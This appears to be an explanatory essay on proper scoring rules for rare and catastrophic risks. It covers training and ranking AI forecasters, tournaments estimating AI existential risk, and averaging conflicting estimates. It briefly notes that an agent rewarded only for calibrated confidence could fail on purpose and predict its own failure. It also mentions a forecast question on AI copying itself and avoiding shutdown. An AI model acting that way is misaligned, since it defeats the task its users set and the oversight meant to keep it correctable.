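### Why not score the tail itself?

Although so much depends on the exponent, Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) proved in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* that if an evaluator asks forecasters to report it and scores their answers, no scoring function can make honest reporting the unique best strategy.

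Statisticians call a property of a distribution elicitable if some scoring function gives the true value, and only the true value, the best expected score. The average is elicitable using squared error, and quantiles are elicitable too. The variance and expected shortfall, which is the average loss in the worst cases, aren't elicitable by themselves. The variance becomes elicitable when the forecaster also reports the average, and expected shortfall does when the forecaster also reports the quantile at which the worst cases begin.

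The exponent is different because a mixture of distributions has the exponent of its fattest-tailed part, however small that part is. If 99.9% of disasters come from a distribution with an exponent of 3 and 0.1% from one with an exponent of 1, the mixture has an exponent of 1, because sufficiently large disasters come almost entirely from the second distribution.

Suppose a scoring function did elicit the exponent. Reporting 3 must then have a better expected score than reporting 1 when all disasters come from the thinner-tailed distribution, and a worse one when they all come from the fatter-tailed distribution. The difference between the two expected scores changes linearly with the proportions, so it is zero at some mixture of the two. But the true exponent of that mixture is 1, so reporting 1 should score strictly better there. This is a contradiction, so no such function exists. The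 same argument applies to the largest possible loss. Brehmer and Strokorb also show that, under mild conditions, it doesn't help to ask for a finite number of other elicitable quantities too.

Nor does asking for the whole distribution solve the problem. Brehmer and Strokorb prove that for any proper scoring rule, a forecast can have the wrong tail and still come as close as one likes to the best expected score. (Taillardat and colleagues had already shown this for the weighted version of the continuous ranked probability score.)

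Suppose the true exponent is 3 and a forecaster reports the mixture just described. The forecast gives every outcome at least 99.9% of its true probability density, so the expected log score is worse by at most −ln 0.999, or about 0.001. Yet the forecast implies an infinite average loss, while the true average is 1.5 times the line. The opposite mistake is even harder to detect, because if the mixture is true and the forecaster reports an exponent of 3, the expected log score is worse by only about 0.00004.

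This result supports Taleb's distrust of scores, but it matters less in practice than it first appears to. It concerns the shape of the tail at infinity, while actual harm has a ceiling. If no disaster can be more than 8,000 times as bad as the line, the mixture's average loss is about 1.51 times the line instead of 1.50. The two forecasts would therefore justify almost the same precautions, despite their enormously different exponents.

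Brehmer and Strokorb make the related point that people usually want the exponent only as a step towards something else, such as a high quantile or the expected shortfall, and that scores can handle those better. They add that even a suitable scoring function may vary so much between outcomes that realistic samples are too small to compare forecasts. Squared error, for instance, rewards an honest forecast of average deaths, but with a fat tail one catastrophe can outweigh every other year in the record. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) lists both problems among the limits of its own evaluations.

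## Do AI forecasters trained on these scores neglect rare events?

Developers now use proper scoring rules to train AI forecasters as well as to grade them. In training, a language model reads news about an open question and gives a probability, which is later scored against the outcome to determine the model's reward. If errors about small risks barely change the reward, training may not correct them. Published experiments include too few rare events to show whether this happens, but they suggest that the choice of rule affects what a model learns.

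### How a score trains a model

The most direct evidence comes from *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski, Tetlock and colleagues, 2026). In this study, the model answers each training question eight times. The training method scores each answer, subtracts the group's average score, and makes the model more likely to produce answers like those that scored above average. The size of this change depends on how far apart the scores are.

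When two forecasts for a question differ and the event doesn't happen, the lower one scores better. The Beta(2,8) weight peaks at a threshold of 12.5%.

| Reward | Lead of a 0.1% forecast over 1% | Lead of a 40% forecast over 60% | Second lead as a multiple of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.000099 | 0.20 | about 2,000 |
| Log | 0.0090 | 0.41 | 45 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.000023 | 0.031 | about 1,400 |

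All three rules have the same ideal report, so with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, training on any of them would lead to the true probabilities. But real training stops after a limited number of steps, and correcting a model's answers to one kind of question can change its answers to others. The errors that remain can therefore depend on the rule.

Luck adds to the difficulty. Levy (2025) gives the example of a die in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*. The correct chance of rolling a six is 1/6, but if a six comes up, a forecast of 100% gets a higher reward. Rare events usually don't happen, so forecasts that are too low usually get the higher reward. Turtel and colleagues trained on 32 questions at a time. If all 32 concerned independent 1% risks, none of the events would happen in 72% of batches, and every reward in those batches would favor the lowest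 forecast.

Levy avoided this noise by rewarding models for matching prices on the prediction market Polymarket. A small model trained this way came closer to the market's probabilities than the much larger Claude Sonnet 3.5 did. But a model rewarded for matching prices also learns the market's mistakes about small risks.

A common variant of the training method can undo the scoring rule's incentives. It divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *ALPHABET* that this can shift the probability the model learns to report. Suppose the true chance of an event is 1% and the model's answers cluster around 1%. Under a smooth proper rule, a slightly higher forecast gains 99 times as much when the event happens as it loses when it doesn't. The larger gain offsets the more frequent losses. Dividing by the standard deviation makes each gain and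 loss about equal in size, so the more frequent losses push the forecast towards zero. In tests, Ye and colleagues found that the division made probability forecasts worse but hardly changed how often the model's top choice was right. Turtel and colleagues left the division out of their training method.

### Five rewards for the same model

Turtel and colleagues started from GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI has released for anyone to download. They trained five versions on the same 7,076 questions about news events, such as whether André Ventura would win Portugal's presidential runoff, and used a different score as the reward for each version. The scores were the Brier score, the log score, Beta(2,8), Beta(8,8) (which concentrates on thresholds near 50%), and the spherical score (another strictly proper rule). They then tested each version on 965 other questions, with five forecasts per question.

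Calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies across ten groups of forecasts. Lower is better in every column except AUC.

| Training reward | Brier score | Log score | Calibration error | AUC | Beta(2,8) score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.1861 | 0.5585 | 0.110 | 0.725 | 0.1067 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.5185 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 0.0996 |
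| Log | 0.1653 | 0.5132 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 0.0993 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.5273 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 0.1017 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.5223 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 0.1003 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.5536 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 0.1093 |

Training with each of the five rewards improved the Brier score by more than chance would explain. Always answering 28.5%, the share of test events that happened, would have scored 0.204. The Brier-trained model did best on the Brier score and the log-trained model did best on the log score, but none of the other three rewards produced the best model on its own score. For example, Beta(2,8) is supposed to emphasize low probabilities, but the log-trained and Brier-trained models both scored better on it than the model trained on it.

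These differences are too small to settle which reward is best. When Turtel and colleagues used one forecast per question, the Beta(2,8)-trained model came first on calibration and on the Brier, log and Beta(2,8) scores. When they took the median of five, the Brier-trained model came first on all three scores but not on calibration.

The main comparison also used only one training run per reward. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the Brier and log training three times each, the log-trained models had the better average Brier score, 0.1651 against 0.1662. The three Brier-trained models ranged from 0.1635 to 0.1682, a wider spread than the gap between the Brier and Beta(2,8) models in the table. The log reward's advantage was more consistent on the log score, where each log-trained model beat all three Brier-trained ones.

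The difference was clearer in a statistical model of the errors, which divides each improvement into less bias (forecasts that are too high or too low overall), more information about which events will happen, and less random noise. The Brier-trained models gained more information, while the log-trained models had less bias and noise, and this contrast appeared across the repeated runs. The reward may not be the only cause, because the Brier-trained model in the main comparison wrote answers more than twice as long as the log-trained model's and so used more computing.

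### What the test leaves out

Beta(2,8) hardly emphasizes catastrophes, since it puts even less weight on thresholds below 1% than the Brier score does. Its poor results therefore aren't evidence that emphasizing catastrophes fails.

The test questions weren't about catastrophes either. About 275 of the 965 events happened, and the published scores don't separate out the questions with very small risks. Even if every question had concerned an independent 1% risk, 965 would have been too few to reliably tell a forecaster who says 0.1% from one who says 1%. Sampling five forecasts per question doesn't help, because each question still has only one outcome.

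Turtel and colleagues also clipped probabilities at 0.1%, so training gave no incentive to tell a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-thousand risk.

Wrong answers in the data could make small risks harder to tell apart, even without clipping. Paleka and colleagues show that when a constant share of recorded outcomes is wrong, a forecaster can get a better log score by avoiding extreme forecasts than by reporting the true probability. Suppose 1% of outcomes are recorded wrongly in each direction. An event with a true chance of 0.1% will then appear to happen about 1.1% of the time, so a forecast of 1.1% will have the best expected score. For an event with a true chance of 1%, the best forecast will be about 2%, so a tenfold difference in risk becomes less than a twofold difference in the best forecast.

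### Scoring an agent's confidence

*Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026) proposes asking an AI agent, after each step of a multi-step task such as finding and buying a product online, for the probability that the task will eventually succeed. Each answer gets a proper score, and the total is a weighted sum of these scores. The main version gives earlier steps more weight, for example 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for a four-step task. An agent gets the best expected total by answering honestly at every step.

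Raghu and colleagues suggest that a user worried about overconfidence could choose an asymmetric rule such as Beta(2,4). An agent that wrongly expects to succeed may carry on when it should hand the task to a person. But under their formulas, an agent that is certain of success and fails gets a penalty of 1/60, only half the 1/30 given to one that is certain of failure and succeeds.

The mistake comes from putting the weight on low thresholds. If a failed task is nine times as bad as an unnecessary handoff, the agent should continue only when the chance of success is above 90%, so a rule for that user should put its weight on high thresholds. Using Beta(4,2) would swap the two penalties. Keeping Beta(2,4) and asking for the probability of failure would do the same.

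The experiments apply the scores to existing runs of Google's Gemma 4 31B and don't test whether such a rule improves an agent's decisions. They mostly use the log score, with Beta(2,4) only as a check. In 201 customer-service runs, the agent's stated confidence clustered between 90% and 100%. Its log score was 5.66 worse than if it had stated the overall success rate every time. After recalibration, it beat that benchmark by only 0.008. AUC changed by just 0.01, because recalibration hardly altered which runs got the higher probabilities. An evaluator who looked only at AUC would have missed the overconfidence.

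Another problem was that 145 of the 308 shopping runs Raghu and colleagues analyzed reached the step limit without an outcome. Counting those runs as failures improved the average log score from 0.816 to 0.657, because the agent's recalibrated confidence averaged only 38%. It worsened the score from 2.5 to 4.6 for a different confidence measure, which averaged 70%.

Counting unfinished runs as failures can also be wrong. On a set of research questions, Raghu and colleagues restarted 87 stopped runs several times each, and the agent succeeded 24% of the time on average. Using those success rates instead of counting the runs as failures worsened the log score from 0.469 to 0.574.

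Raghu and colleagues recommend the score for training the part of a system that estimates confidence, but not as the agent's only reward. An agent rewarded only for accurate confidence could score well by failing on purpose and predicting the failure.

### What ForecastBench ranks

ForecastBench, the best-known public ranking of AI forecasters, uses a version of the Brier score. Half of its questions come from prediction platforms and the other half from data series such as stock prices. In Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, the organizers introduced the Brier Index:

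Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100

On ForecastBench's index, perfect foresight scores 100 and answering 50% every time scores 50. Kučinskas and colleagues say that the index is strictly proper because it preserves the ranking of Brier scores, but a reader pointed out that this doesn't follow. On a single question, the index depends on the absolute distance between forecast and outcome, and absolute distance isn't a proper score. The incentive to misreport nearly disappears over hundreds of questions, because ForecastBench averages the Brier scores before taking the square root and one answer barely changes the average.

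In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, reports that on 11 August the leading system, from the company Cassi AI, scored 76.6 on questions from prediction platforms, and the superforecasters scored 75.6. The human forecasts date from July 2024, and only 57 of those questions had resolved, so the comparison relies on adjustments for difficulty. In a separate contest, ten professional forecasters finished ahead of a team of the ten best AI systems, but by a margin that chance could easily explain (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

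These rankings barely measure skill at forecasting events with probabilities below 1%. Suppose half of ForecastBench's questions concerned 1% risks, and a system with an index of about 76 answered 0.1% to all of them. Its expected Brier score would be 0.00004 worse than if it had answered 1%, which would lower its index by less than 0.01 points. The gap between Cassi and the superforecasters is 100 times as large.

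Dominus found that half of the platform questions had extreme probabilities, with a market price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. But forecasters saw a recent market price for each of these questions, so a system could answer them well by copying that price. Of 527 entries, 442 scored significantly worse than the market, and none scored significantly better once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, a reply from a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, notes that one model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown.

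Even a surprising outcome hardly affects such a ranking. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in summer 2026 leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of a set of famous mathematical problems, that year. AI solved one within months. A forecaster who had said 20% instead of 5% would have scored 0.26 better on the Brier score for that question, or about 0.0005 better when averaged over 500 questions. The outcome doesn't prove that 5% was too low, since events given a 5% chance should happen one time in 20, but Alexander lists it among repeated underestimates of AI progress.

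### Tests at very low probabilities

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compares methods for estimating much smaller probabilities, between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. These are the probabilities that a small language model will produce a particular word or word fragment, rather than the probabilities of events in the world. Some of these methods search for inputs that trigger the output, find none, and return an estimate of zero.

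To compare the methods, Parulekar and Liu designed a proper score whose threshold weight is roughly 1/c^α, plus a small adjustment that keeps the penalty finite for an estimate of zero. Larger values of α put more weight on low thresholds. Near zero, the Brier score corresponds to α = 0 and the log score to α = 1. Ignoring the adjustment, the penalties for tenfold errors about a very small probability compare as follows:

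| α | Which tenfold error costs more? | By what factor? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (like the Brier score) | Overestimate | 100 |
| 1 (like the log score) | Overestimate | 4.8 |
| 1.5 | Neither | 1 |
| 2 | Underestimate | 4.8 |

Even the log score therefore penalizes a tenfold overstatement of a tiny risk more than a tenfold understatement. Setting α to 2 reverses this. It also gives the same penalty for understating a 1% risk by half as for understating a 50% risk by half, whereas the Brier and log scores penalize these errors differently even when the two risks have the same expected harm.

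Without the adjustment, however, this rule works only when the evaluator knows the true probability. If it were applied to yes-or-no outcomes, a forecast of zero would earn an unlimited reward whenever the event did not occur.

The best method depended on the penalties for each kind of error. When these were roughly symmetric, Parulekar and Liu's new method beat the strongest older one on two of three small models and nearly tied it on the third. When underestimates carried much heavier penalties, the older method could do better because it tended to overestimate the risk.

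## How should estimates of catastrophic AI risk be judged?

Scoring rules compare forecasts with outcomes, but many estimates of catastrophic AI risk are about what will happen by 2100, and if humans went extinct, nobody would be left to score the forecasts. Anyone who wants to use these estimates before 2100 has to judge them by other evidence, such as how well the forecasters did on shorter-term questions.

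### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the largest tournament on such risks, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts, including specialists in AI. It had 172 questions, some about the next two years and others about the rest of the century. Participants made and debated their forecasts in four stages, according to a post Hadshar wrote with the institute. According to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, they could earn bonuses for explanations that persuaded others and for accurately predicting other people's forecasts.

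The institute defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. These are the median estimates for 2100:

| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction caused by AI (AI experts only) | 0.38% | 3% |

Individual estimates varied far more than these medians. A quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.25% or less, and another quarter put it at 12% or more.

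Few participants changed their minds, even though the institute paid them to persuade each other. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war, which suggests that their answers were influenced by a general view of how fragile the world is. Recruitment may have mattered too, since about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement strongly interested in existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

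The wording of a question can matter even more. In the institute's survey of the public, asking for odds (such as "1 in 10,000") instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by six orders of magnitude. One of its employees expected a smaller effect on tournament participants, who were more used to probabilities, but noted that researchers had hardly studied forecasts of very small risks.

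### What the first results showed

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the outcomes on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

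| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score achieved on MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score achieved on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score achieved on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each outcome between 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters gave it. Multiplying the four ratios gives a combined ratio of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favor, which would be strong evidence if the questions were independent. But language models generally improved faster than expected, and that one surprise may account for all four results. In that case, the evidence favors the experts by closer to 3 to 1.

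Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Experts had also expected faster progress in climate technology than superforecasters did, which made their forecasts there less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the experts' median forecast was $3.50 and the superforecasters' was $4.50.

Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that predicts no change. The institute explains that this was partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Thirty-eight questions are also far too few to test estimates of risks around 1%.

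The institute had hoped that accuracy on early questions would show whose long-run estimates to trust. But it found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on those questions and their estimates of the risks by 2100.

Some forecasts of AI progress have been fairly accurate. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecasts for 2025 were about right on two benchmarks and fairly close on two others. On a fifth benchmark, which tests cybersecurity skills, they were 20 percentage points too low.

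### Newer estimates

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel about once a month. It recruited 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and AI policy (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025), and it also surveys superforecasters and members of the public (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025).

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the superforecasters surveyed no longer expected slower AI progress than the experts did. The median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, while the median expert expected this by 2030. Both groups expected AI to manage tasks of about three and a half hours by the end of 2026. An Anthropic model had already reached three hours and six minutes before the survey closed in May.

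The next survey, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes, asked for the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe, again meaning the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Forecasters answered separately for two scenarios. In one, AI remains only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the other, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert's answers were:

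| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2050 | Catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These answers show roughly how much evidence about AI progress should change an estimate of the risk. Suppose someone accepts the figures for 2100 and treats the two scenarios as the only possibilities. If they give rapid progress a 20% chance, they should put the risk at 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2%, or 3.6%. Raising that chance to 50% would increase the estimate to 6%. Even a large surprise about the speed of progress doesn't double the estimate, because most of the uncertainty is about what powerful AI would do.

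Respondents to the same survey also estimated the chance of a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters, so superforecasters don't give lower estimates than experts for every kind of AI harm.

The Forecasting Research Institute has also asked experts and skilled forecasters about biological risks from language models. Such forecasts can be useful even if their timing is wrong. Suppose a panel expects a certain AI capability to triple the risk of an epidemic, but doesn't expect AI to have it for several years. If AI gains it sooner, a policymaker who accepts the panel's reasoning has to use the higher risk estimate immediately.

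### Are the numbers too unreliable for policy?

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that governments shouldn't act on any estimate of the risk of extinction by AI. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, but nothing similar enough to extinction by AI has ever happened. Astronomers can estimate the risk of a huge asteroid impact from a physical model and thousands of small impacts, but there is no comparable theory of AI. Forecasters of AI risk therefore have to rely on personal judgment. People often trust forecasters with good records, but Narayanan and Kapoor say that records can't show who greatly overestimates tiny risks, because "no scoring rule adequately penalizes this type of miscalibration".

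Narayanan and Kapoor support this with a thought experiment. Forecaster F always knows and reports the true probability, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Forecaster G does the same but never reports a probability below 1%. They calculate that F would need about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of beating G on the log score, and about a trillion on the Brier score.

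Those numbers apply when F and G answer different questions, so luck affects each score separately. If they answer the same questions, their forecasts are identical on 99% of them and most of the luck cancels out. About 110,000 questions are then enough for the log score and 80,000 for the Brier score. If the evaluator uses only questions on which F's forecast is below 1%, the numbers fall to roughly 1,100 and 800.

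Larger overestimates are easier to detect. Suppose one forecaster gives a type of event a 1% chance and another gives it a one-in-a-million chance. If the event doesn't happen in 300 independent cases, the first forecaster is probably wrong, because a 1% risk would produce that result only about 5% of the time. Scoring rules can therefore penalize overestimates of small risks, given enough suitable questions. But this doesn't answer the objection that AI catastrophe is unlike anything forecasters have been tested on. Three hundred questions about bank failures or earthquakes would show little about a forecaster's judgment of AI.

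Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that the log score gives uncertain forecasters a reason to report the higher end of their range, because the penalty is infinite if an event they called impossible happens. But a forecaster who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1% gets the best expected log score by reporting the average, 0.505%, not 1%. They acknowledge in a footnote that proper rules reward reporting the average, and suggest that the median might be closer to what people mean by a belief. For someone deciding whether to pay for a precaution, however, the average is the relevant number because it determines the expected loss.

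Their argument about legitimacy doesn't depend on scoring. They say a government that restricts people's freedom must be able to explain why, and that a probability alone doesn't justify the restriction. They would accept policies that would be beneficial even if the risk were negligible, and they support forecasting AI milestones, where forecasters can build a track record.

Hickman (2024), who worked at Metaculus, replies in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that people who avoid numbers still make forecasts, only vaguer ones. Hickman points out that Narayanan and Kapoor predict that restricting AI development would increase existential risk, and asks by how much. This is a good reply to the idea that governments could avoid relying on uncertain probabilities. A government that does nothing because it considers the estimates unreliable is still acting as if the risk is below its decision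 threshold.

Hickman's other main example is less convincing. In December 2021, Metaculus forecasters gave Russia a 34% chance of invading Ukraine before 2023. They raised this to 45% by late January and 70% by 11 February, while some commentators still said Russia would not invade. It invaded on 24 February. This shows that a group of forecasters can combine conflicting news better than a reader could, but these forecasters had past wars to learn from and learned the outcome within three months.

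### Substitutes for waiting

*Early indicators* are events that might come before a catastrophe and that forecasters can be scored on within a few years. *Improving judgments of existential risk* recommends choosing indicators that are closely related to the long-run danger but not to each other, so that each adds new information. The scores measure how well forecasters predict the indicators, but whether the indicators lead to catastrophe is still a matter of judgment.

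Exact wording can also exclude an event that people would have considered a warning sign. The 2026 panel gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models.

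*Conditional questions* ask how likely a catastrophe would be if some earlier event happened, and how likely if it didn't. *Improving judgments of existential risk* proposes to rate the earlier event, A, by how much it would change forecasts of the catastrophe, X:

Evidence ratio = |average P(X given A) − average P(X given not A)| / typical spread of forecasts

The spread is the average of the standard deviations among forecasters in the two cases, plus a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. The ratio is high if people expect A to make a big difference and agree on what it would be. A useful question also needs an event that is plausible. A Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would greatly raise the risk of nuclear extinction but is very unlikely, while a naval skirmish is much more likely but would hardly change the risk.

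Conditional answers can also reveal contradictions. Hickman imagines someone who puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million, gives a 1% chance to a huge AI-enabled cyberattack, and would raise the risk to one in a thousand if the attack happened. These numbers are inconsistent because the attack alone contributes 1% × 0.1%, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the stated total. Checking for such contradictions doesn't require waiting for an outcome, but a consistent forecaster can still be wrong.

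The Forecasting Research Institute used conditional questions to look for the source of the disagreement about AI. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the project, in which 22 people took part. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptics put it at 0.12%. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger says that participants spent 50 to 100 hours on the subject and largely understood each other's arguments. The groups had started about 25 percentage points apart. Learning the answer to the best question they could find that would resolve by 2030 would close that gap by only about one point on average.

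For example, the skeptics gave a 1% chance that an independent evaluator would find AI models able to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. That finding would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. If no such finding came, which they considered 99% likely, their estimate would fall only to about 0.09%.

The two groups agreed more about the distant future, so much of their disagreement was about timing. The concerned group gave a 40% chance to a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next 1,000 years, and the skeptics gave 30%.

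*Reciprocal scoring* replaces the missing outcome with other people's forecasts. Organizers randomly divide accurate forecasters into two teams, and each team tries to predict the other's median forecast. Forecasters can get their scores within days, even for a question about 2100. If everyone expects the other team to think hard and report its best guess at the truth, the best strategy is to do the same. In earlier tests on questions such as the effects of Covid-19 policies, this method produced forecasts about as accurate as ordinary scoring did.

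The method can't detect a mistake that both teams share. If the true risk is 3% but both teams' medians are 0.4%, both get a perfect score because their medians match. A forecaster who believes the risk is 3% but expects the other team to say 0.4% will score best by saying 0.4%, so the rule can reward forecasters for misreporting their own beliefs. Narayanan and Kapoor add that published medians make this worse, because forecasters can use them to guess what others will say. In the 2022 tournament, people who were better at predicting others' views gave lower estimates of every risk. They may have had better judgment, or they may only have known that the typical participant gave low estimates.

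Readers can also mistake a prediction about opinions for a prediction about the world. In one question, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel to predict what other panelists would say about the speed of AI progress. A forecast that 25% of panelists will call progress rapid isn't the same as a 25% chance that progress will be rapid. The institute at first reported the answers incorrectly, then revised its report after readers pointed out the error, according to the discussion of its *Introducing LEAP*.

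### When a tenfold disagreement matters

Some researchers want tournaments on existential risk to penalize underestimates more than overestimates. *Improving judgments of existential risk* recommends the log score instead of the Brier score, but opposes rules that reward exaggeration. It proposes to bring in unequal costs only after forecasters have reported their honest estimates and before policymakers decide what to do. (It doesn't discuss threshold weights, which don't reward exaggeration.)

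Suppose one group puts the risk of a disaster at 0.3% and another puts it at 3%. A precaution costs 1 and would prevent the disaster.

| Loss prevented | Decision threshold | If the risk is 0.3% | If the risk is 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | Act | Act |
| 100 | 1% | Do nothing | Act |
| 20 | 5% | Do nothing | Do nothing |

The disagreement matters only in the middle row, where the threshold is between the two estimates. If the true risk is 3%, trusting the lower estimate means an expected loss of 3 instead of a certain loss of 1. If the true risk is 0.3%, trusting the higher estimate means accepting a certain loss of 1 to avoid an expected loss of 0.3. The first mistake increases the expected loss by 2 and the second by 0.7.

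The tournament's median estimates of the risk of extinction from AI were 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for AI experts. Both groups could therefore agree on any precaution that would be worthwhile at a risk of 0.1%. If a precaution were worthwhile only at a risk of 1% or more, deciding whether to take it would require a better reason to believe one group over the other.

Real policies rarely remove a whole risk, so *Improving judgments of existential risk* calls for forecasters to estimate how many percentage points a policy would take off the risk. A policy that lowers a 3% risk to 2.7% is worth as much as one that eliminates a 0.3% risk. Two people whose risk estimates differ tenfold could therefore value the same policy equally, if the one with the higher estimate thought it would remove a tenth of the risk and the other thought it would remove all of it.

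This also limits an argument that worries Narayanan and Kapoor. If extinction counts as an almost unlimited loss, the decision threshold falls almost to zero and any precaution seems justified. But a precaution can also make extinction more likely, and the same loss then counts against it. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that restricting AI development would have this effect. If they are right, no estimate of the risk would justify the restriction on these grounds. Deciding whether they are right requires forecasts of the restriction's effects, which an estimate of the total risk doesn't provide.

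### Averaging estimates that conflict

A policymaker who can't tell which estimate is right may want to average them, but the decision can depend on which average they use. Suppose one forecaster says 0.01% and another says 1%. The arithmetic average (half their sum) is about 0.5%, and the geometric average (the square root of their product) is 0.1%. If a precaution costs 1/500 of the loss it would prevent, it is worth taking only when the probability of that loss is above 0.2%. The policymaker would therefore take the precaution if they used the arithmetic average, but not if they used the geometric average.

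Tammet and colleagues show that the right method depends on how the two estimates are related. Their results imply the following for this example:

| Relation between the estimates | Combined risk | Take the precaution? |
|---|---|---|
| One of them is right, with equal chances | 0.505% | Yes |
| One of them is right, with a 90% chance that it is the lower | 0.109% | No |
| Independent evidence, and both forecasters started from 0.01% | 1% | Yes |
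| Independent evidence, and both forecasters started from 1% | 0.01% | No |
| Independent evidence from a starting point of 50%, with both forecasters overconfident | 0.1% | No |

In the first two rows, the evaluator should take an arithmetic average of the estimates, weighting each by the chance that it is right. In the next two, the evaluator should multiply the forecasters' odds together, then divide by the odds they started from to avoid counting those twice. If both forecasters started at 0.01%, only the second found evidence that changed the estimate, so the combined estimate is 1%.

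The geometric average is correct in the last row if each forecaster has squared the odds that the evidence supports, for example by reporting 16 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. It is also correct if both forecasters rely on the same evidence, but then their estimates should match. Few people would start from a 50% chance of extinction, so neither case fits the dispute about AI well.

Participants in the institute's collaboration still disagreed after hearing the same arguments, so their estimates look more like rival views of the world than independent evidence. A weighted arithmetic average then makes more sense. The weights don't have to be equal, and no scoring rule can yet determine them. But the decision doesn't require exact weights, because in this example the precaution is worthwhile if the higher estimate has at least a 19% chance of being right.

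Tammet and colleagues cite studies in which averaging the logarithms of the odds, and then making the result more extreme, improved scores in forecasting tournaments. Those results may not be a good guide to tiny risks. If each of the two estimates is equally likely to be right, using 0.1% instead of 0.505% worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.000016 and the log score by 0.004. But a policymaker who relies on the 0.1% estimate skips the precaution, which would cost 1, and faces an expected loss of about 2.5.

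In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates estimated the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%, and argued that "means are misleading" when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. Bates found it more likely than not that we live in a world where the risk is below 3%. In the discussion of the piece, Bates defended the geometric average of the odds as a default but accepted that there was a reasonable case for the arithmetic average. Knowing which world is most likely is useful, but anyone choosing a precaution without knowing which world they are in also has to count the less likely worlds where the risk is much higher.

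A median can also give too little weight to high estimates. If three AI experts gave the tournament's lower quartile, median and upper quartile for extinction (0.25%, 3% and 12%), their median would be 3%, their geometric average 2.1% and their arithmetic average 5.1%. If each expert were equally likely to be right, the risk would be the arithmetic average, so a precaution worth taking at any risk above 4% would be justified, even though the median is below 4%.

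## How should unequal error costs enter the decision to deploy an AI system?

A company deciding whether to release an AI system faces the same cost-loss problem as an orchard owner deciding whether to protect the trees from frost. The company's precaution is to delay the release or add safeguards. A miss means releasing a system that causes a disaster, and a false alarm means delaying one that would have done no harm. Any rule for when to release a system sets a decision threshold, even if nobody has written down what the two errors cost.

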